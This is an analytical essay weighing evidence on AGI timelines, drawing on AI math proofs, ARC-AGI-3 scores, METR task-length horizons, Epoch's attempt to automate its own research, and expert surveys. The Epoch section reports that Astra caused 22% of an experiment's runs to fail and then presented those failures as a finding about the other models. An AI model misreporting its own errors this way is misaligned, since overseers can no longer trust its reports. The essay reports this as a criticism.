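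The comparison with chess is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems can also write software, answer medical questions and plan a holiday. Some of the proofs also required something that looks a lot like judgement about when an idea from one subject will work in another, which is a large part of what people admire in good scientists. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that an unusual trick from his own papers had turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

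The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has long challenged exaggerated claims about quantum computers, knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). He thought people who harped on this didn't understand how mathematics eventually helps everything else. By late November, after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture within hours of each other, he wrote that the week felt much as he had always imagined the start of a singularity would (quoted in Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

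Rough numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose you think there was a 50% chance of mathematical results this good by now if AGI is coming by 2036, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise Davidson's prior of 8% to about 30%. Someone who thinks mathematics is a special case might change the 10% to 25%, which would lower the ratio to 2 and raise the prior to only about 15%.

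### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether AI can cope with something new. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn the controls, the rules and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how many moves this takes.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its game-based test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

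The gap between 70.3% and 100% comes from the software around the model. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, explains that the adapter used for the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. This seems fair, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and OpenAI's products may work this way too. But OpenAI's launch chart compared the adapted score with those of older models that didn't have the adapter, which is less fair. The standard setup is the better guide to progress over time, and a rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months is remarkable.

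AI has improved about as quickly at some commercial games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

But a puzzle game lasts minutes or hours and always has a solution. Much paid work takes far longer, and it can be hard to tell whether it is going well.

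### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. METR collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. It then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

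A task's length is the time it takes a person. An AI system with a time horizon of four hours may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, but it will fail at half of such tasks.

METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in its first report managed tasks of about an hour. Huxiu reported that GPT-6 Astra, released 18 months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the horizon has recently been doubling about every five months.

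You can use these numbers to estimate when AI will manage tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. In METR's kind of curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off. The two figures for Astra give *h* = 12 hours and *k* ≈ 0.6. The table assumes that *k* stays the same and that *h* keeps doubling every five months.

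| Success rate you need | Longest task in September 2026 | When AI could do month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | Early 2028 |
| 80% | 70 minutes | Late 2029 |
| 90% | About 18 minutes | Mid-2030 |

Requiring a success rate of 90% instead of 50% delays the date by more than two years. A 50% success rate is fine for work such as proofs, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, but it is useless for running a payroll.

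The dates in this table are rough estimates. METR's original set had few tasks longer than about eight hours, so estimates for the newest models depend on very little data. The tasks also have clear goals and mostly don't involve other people, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. On the other hand, the doubling time may not stay at five months, and it could easily get shorter if AI speeds up AI research.

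### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, began this by trying to automate his own job, and the AI failed at every task. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

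In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models on Epoch's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements first.

A model can meet most of the requirements for a report on average and still rarely produce an acceptable one. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the rest. It will meet all 20 in only about 2% of its reports. Even at 95% per requirement, it would meet all 20 in just over a third. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true odds are better than this, but somebody still has to read every report to find the mistakes.

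In a small experiment on other AI models, Astra gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have noticed the mistake and fixed the setting.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard on any task, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves wouldn't help much.

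However, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, up from 65% for the version Epoch had tested a month earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%, although it is roughly level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and Epoch now partly automates that step. If scores keep rising this quickly, the count could soon go from none of the tasks to several.

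Other workplaces seem to be at a similar stage. Epoch AI surveyed American workers who use AI and found that they kept about two-thirds of the AI's outputs with at most minor edits, made larger revisions to 27%, and mostly redid 5%. It concluded that AI was taking over some tasks but not whole jobs.

None of this covers work that can't be done at a computer. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), but under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, which he acknowledges leaves out most actual jobs. Robots are improving too, though from a lower base. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in November, the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at fairly basic tasks.

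### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers are useful because they cover many people who have never run a lab. One of the largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

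The forecasts depended heavily on the question's wording. Respondents who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a combined 50% date of 2116 for automating every occupation, 69 years after the 2047 date for tasks. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that many of the researchers hadn't thought very carefully about the question.

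The 50% date for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, since a similar survey the year before. The researchers answered the newer survey in autumn 2023, well before AI systems were proving famous theorems, so a survey today would probably produce an even earlier date.

The same survey also asked about specific milestones. Researchers thought it would take about 17 years before AI could physically install the wiring in a new house, and about 27 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by the start of 2026 (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). AI solved another, the Riemann hypothesis, three years after the survey, but no robot can yet be trusted to wire a house. The researchers' estimate for the mathematical milestone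 was off by more than two decades, and they had expected the wiring to come first.

Sceptics have often quoted a different survey, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). About 76% of its 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was a reasonable view of the methods of the time, but its interest is now mainly historical. Labs have since relied much more on training models by trial and error to reason through problems, and it isn't clear whether the respondents would have counted that as scaling up a current approach. The question also gave no date, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2032 could still have agreed with the majority.

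The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of more than 300 experts about AI, which makes it easier to see opinions change. In the first results, from November 2025, the experts on average gave about a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer, write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28% to a "slow" scenario, in which AI would still be just a useful assistant. These forecasts are more recent than the large survey, but they also came before the mathematical results of 2026.

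### Three readings of the evidence

Some well-informed people have published their views since then, and they still disagree. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

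The argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from mediocre to better than everybody in little more than a year. AI research is similar in some ways, because you can run an experiment to see whether a new model is better. If AI masters AI research next, it can work on its own weaknesses in everything else.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast two weeks later, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. These are different events, so he could expect superhuman AI researchers well before robots can do every job, and the two forecasts would not conflict.

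In earlier essays, Erdil gave his reasons for expecting a longer wait. He argues that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas, so a million brilliant AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. He also thinks that tasks people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room or keeping a long project on track, can be the hardest for machines, because evolution had so long to refine those abilities in us. The house wiring example seems to support him.

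Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less concerned with dates. Their main argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) is that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly, and may automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on easily verified work and on open-ended work.

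Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the new model is much better than Claude Opus 5.5 at very hard problems but won't be noticeably better for most purposes. If most people rarely have a problem that needs the stronger model, its arrival won't change their lives much.

But slow adoption is weak evidence about whether AGI is coming. A hospital might take ten years to make good use of an AI system that could have done most of its paperwork from the first day. Both Patel and Kapoor's group could therefore be right if the labs build something like AGI by 2030 and the economy takes until 2045 to reorganise around it.

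Patel and Erdil disagree more directly, and Epoch's test is a decent way to follow their disagreement. If AI's success in mathematics is spreading beyond it, scores for planning research and picking out key findings should rise quickly over the next year. If those scores stall while the models keep proving theorems, Erdil's date will look more reasonable than Patel's.

### How independent is the evidence?

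All of this evidence is about models the labs built, so none of it is completely independent of them. It matters which parts an outsider could get wrong by trusting a lab.

| Evidence | What outsiders can check | What they can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | That the theorem is true | How much of the work Claude did |
| OpenAI's October proofs | Any proof with a full Lean version | How the model found most of them |
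| ARC-AGI-3 | Scores, which ARC Prize verifies | How much the labs trained on similar games |
| Task lengths | METR's method and many of its results | What the labs' unreleased models can do |
| Epoch's work test | Epoch's grading, from its examples | Whether other employers would find the same |

In mathematics, Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not who came up with the ideas. Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude, and outsiders have only his account of how much guidance it needed. Similarly, Leech and colleagues found that about 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, but that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten. Judging how close AI is to working as a mathematician on its own still depends partly on the labs' word.

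Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks on Claude's proof, but that doesn't matter because the programs that did the checking are ordinary software, and several other people got the same results.

The labs also influence which evidence exists. They announce successes more eagerly than failures, which makes AI look better than it is. But they also wait months to release their strongest models, which has the opposite effect, because when Epoch or METR tests the best public model, a lab may already have a better one. The ten results OpenAI announced in August came from a version of Astra that it hadn't yet released, as Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, and Alpöge used internal Claude models.

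Another problem is that labs help fund some of these tests. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath, which Epoch AI wrote, and has access to most of the problems. OpenAI reports that Astra scored almost perfectly on the hardest tier, but readers have to trust that it kept those problems out of training. Epoch's newer benchmark partly avoids this by using unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded it, but Epoch also sells the programs that check the solutions, and a lab could buy them. METR doesn't take payment from the labs for its evaluations, but it relies on them for early access and free computing.

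Individual experts have ties to the industry too. Mollick had used Fable 5.2 before its public release. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI agents, yet he expects slower progress than Patel does. That makes his caution a little more credible, since a company like his would presumably find it easier to raise money if everyone expected full automation by 2030.

The good results aren't independent of one another. The same few models prove the theorems, win the puzzle games and finish the long software tasks, and the labs trained them in similar ways on work that a computer can grade. Treating these as three separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would give a combined ratio of 125 and put the probability of AGI by 2036 above 90%. If all three mostly reflect one underlying ability, the combined ratio should be much closer to 5. Epoch's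 test probably adds more evidence than another benchmark would, because it measures something the labs can't easily train for, and its results so far have been different.
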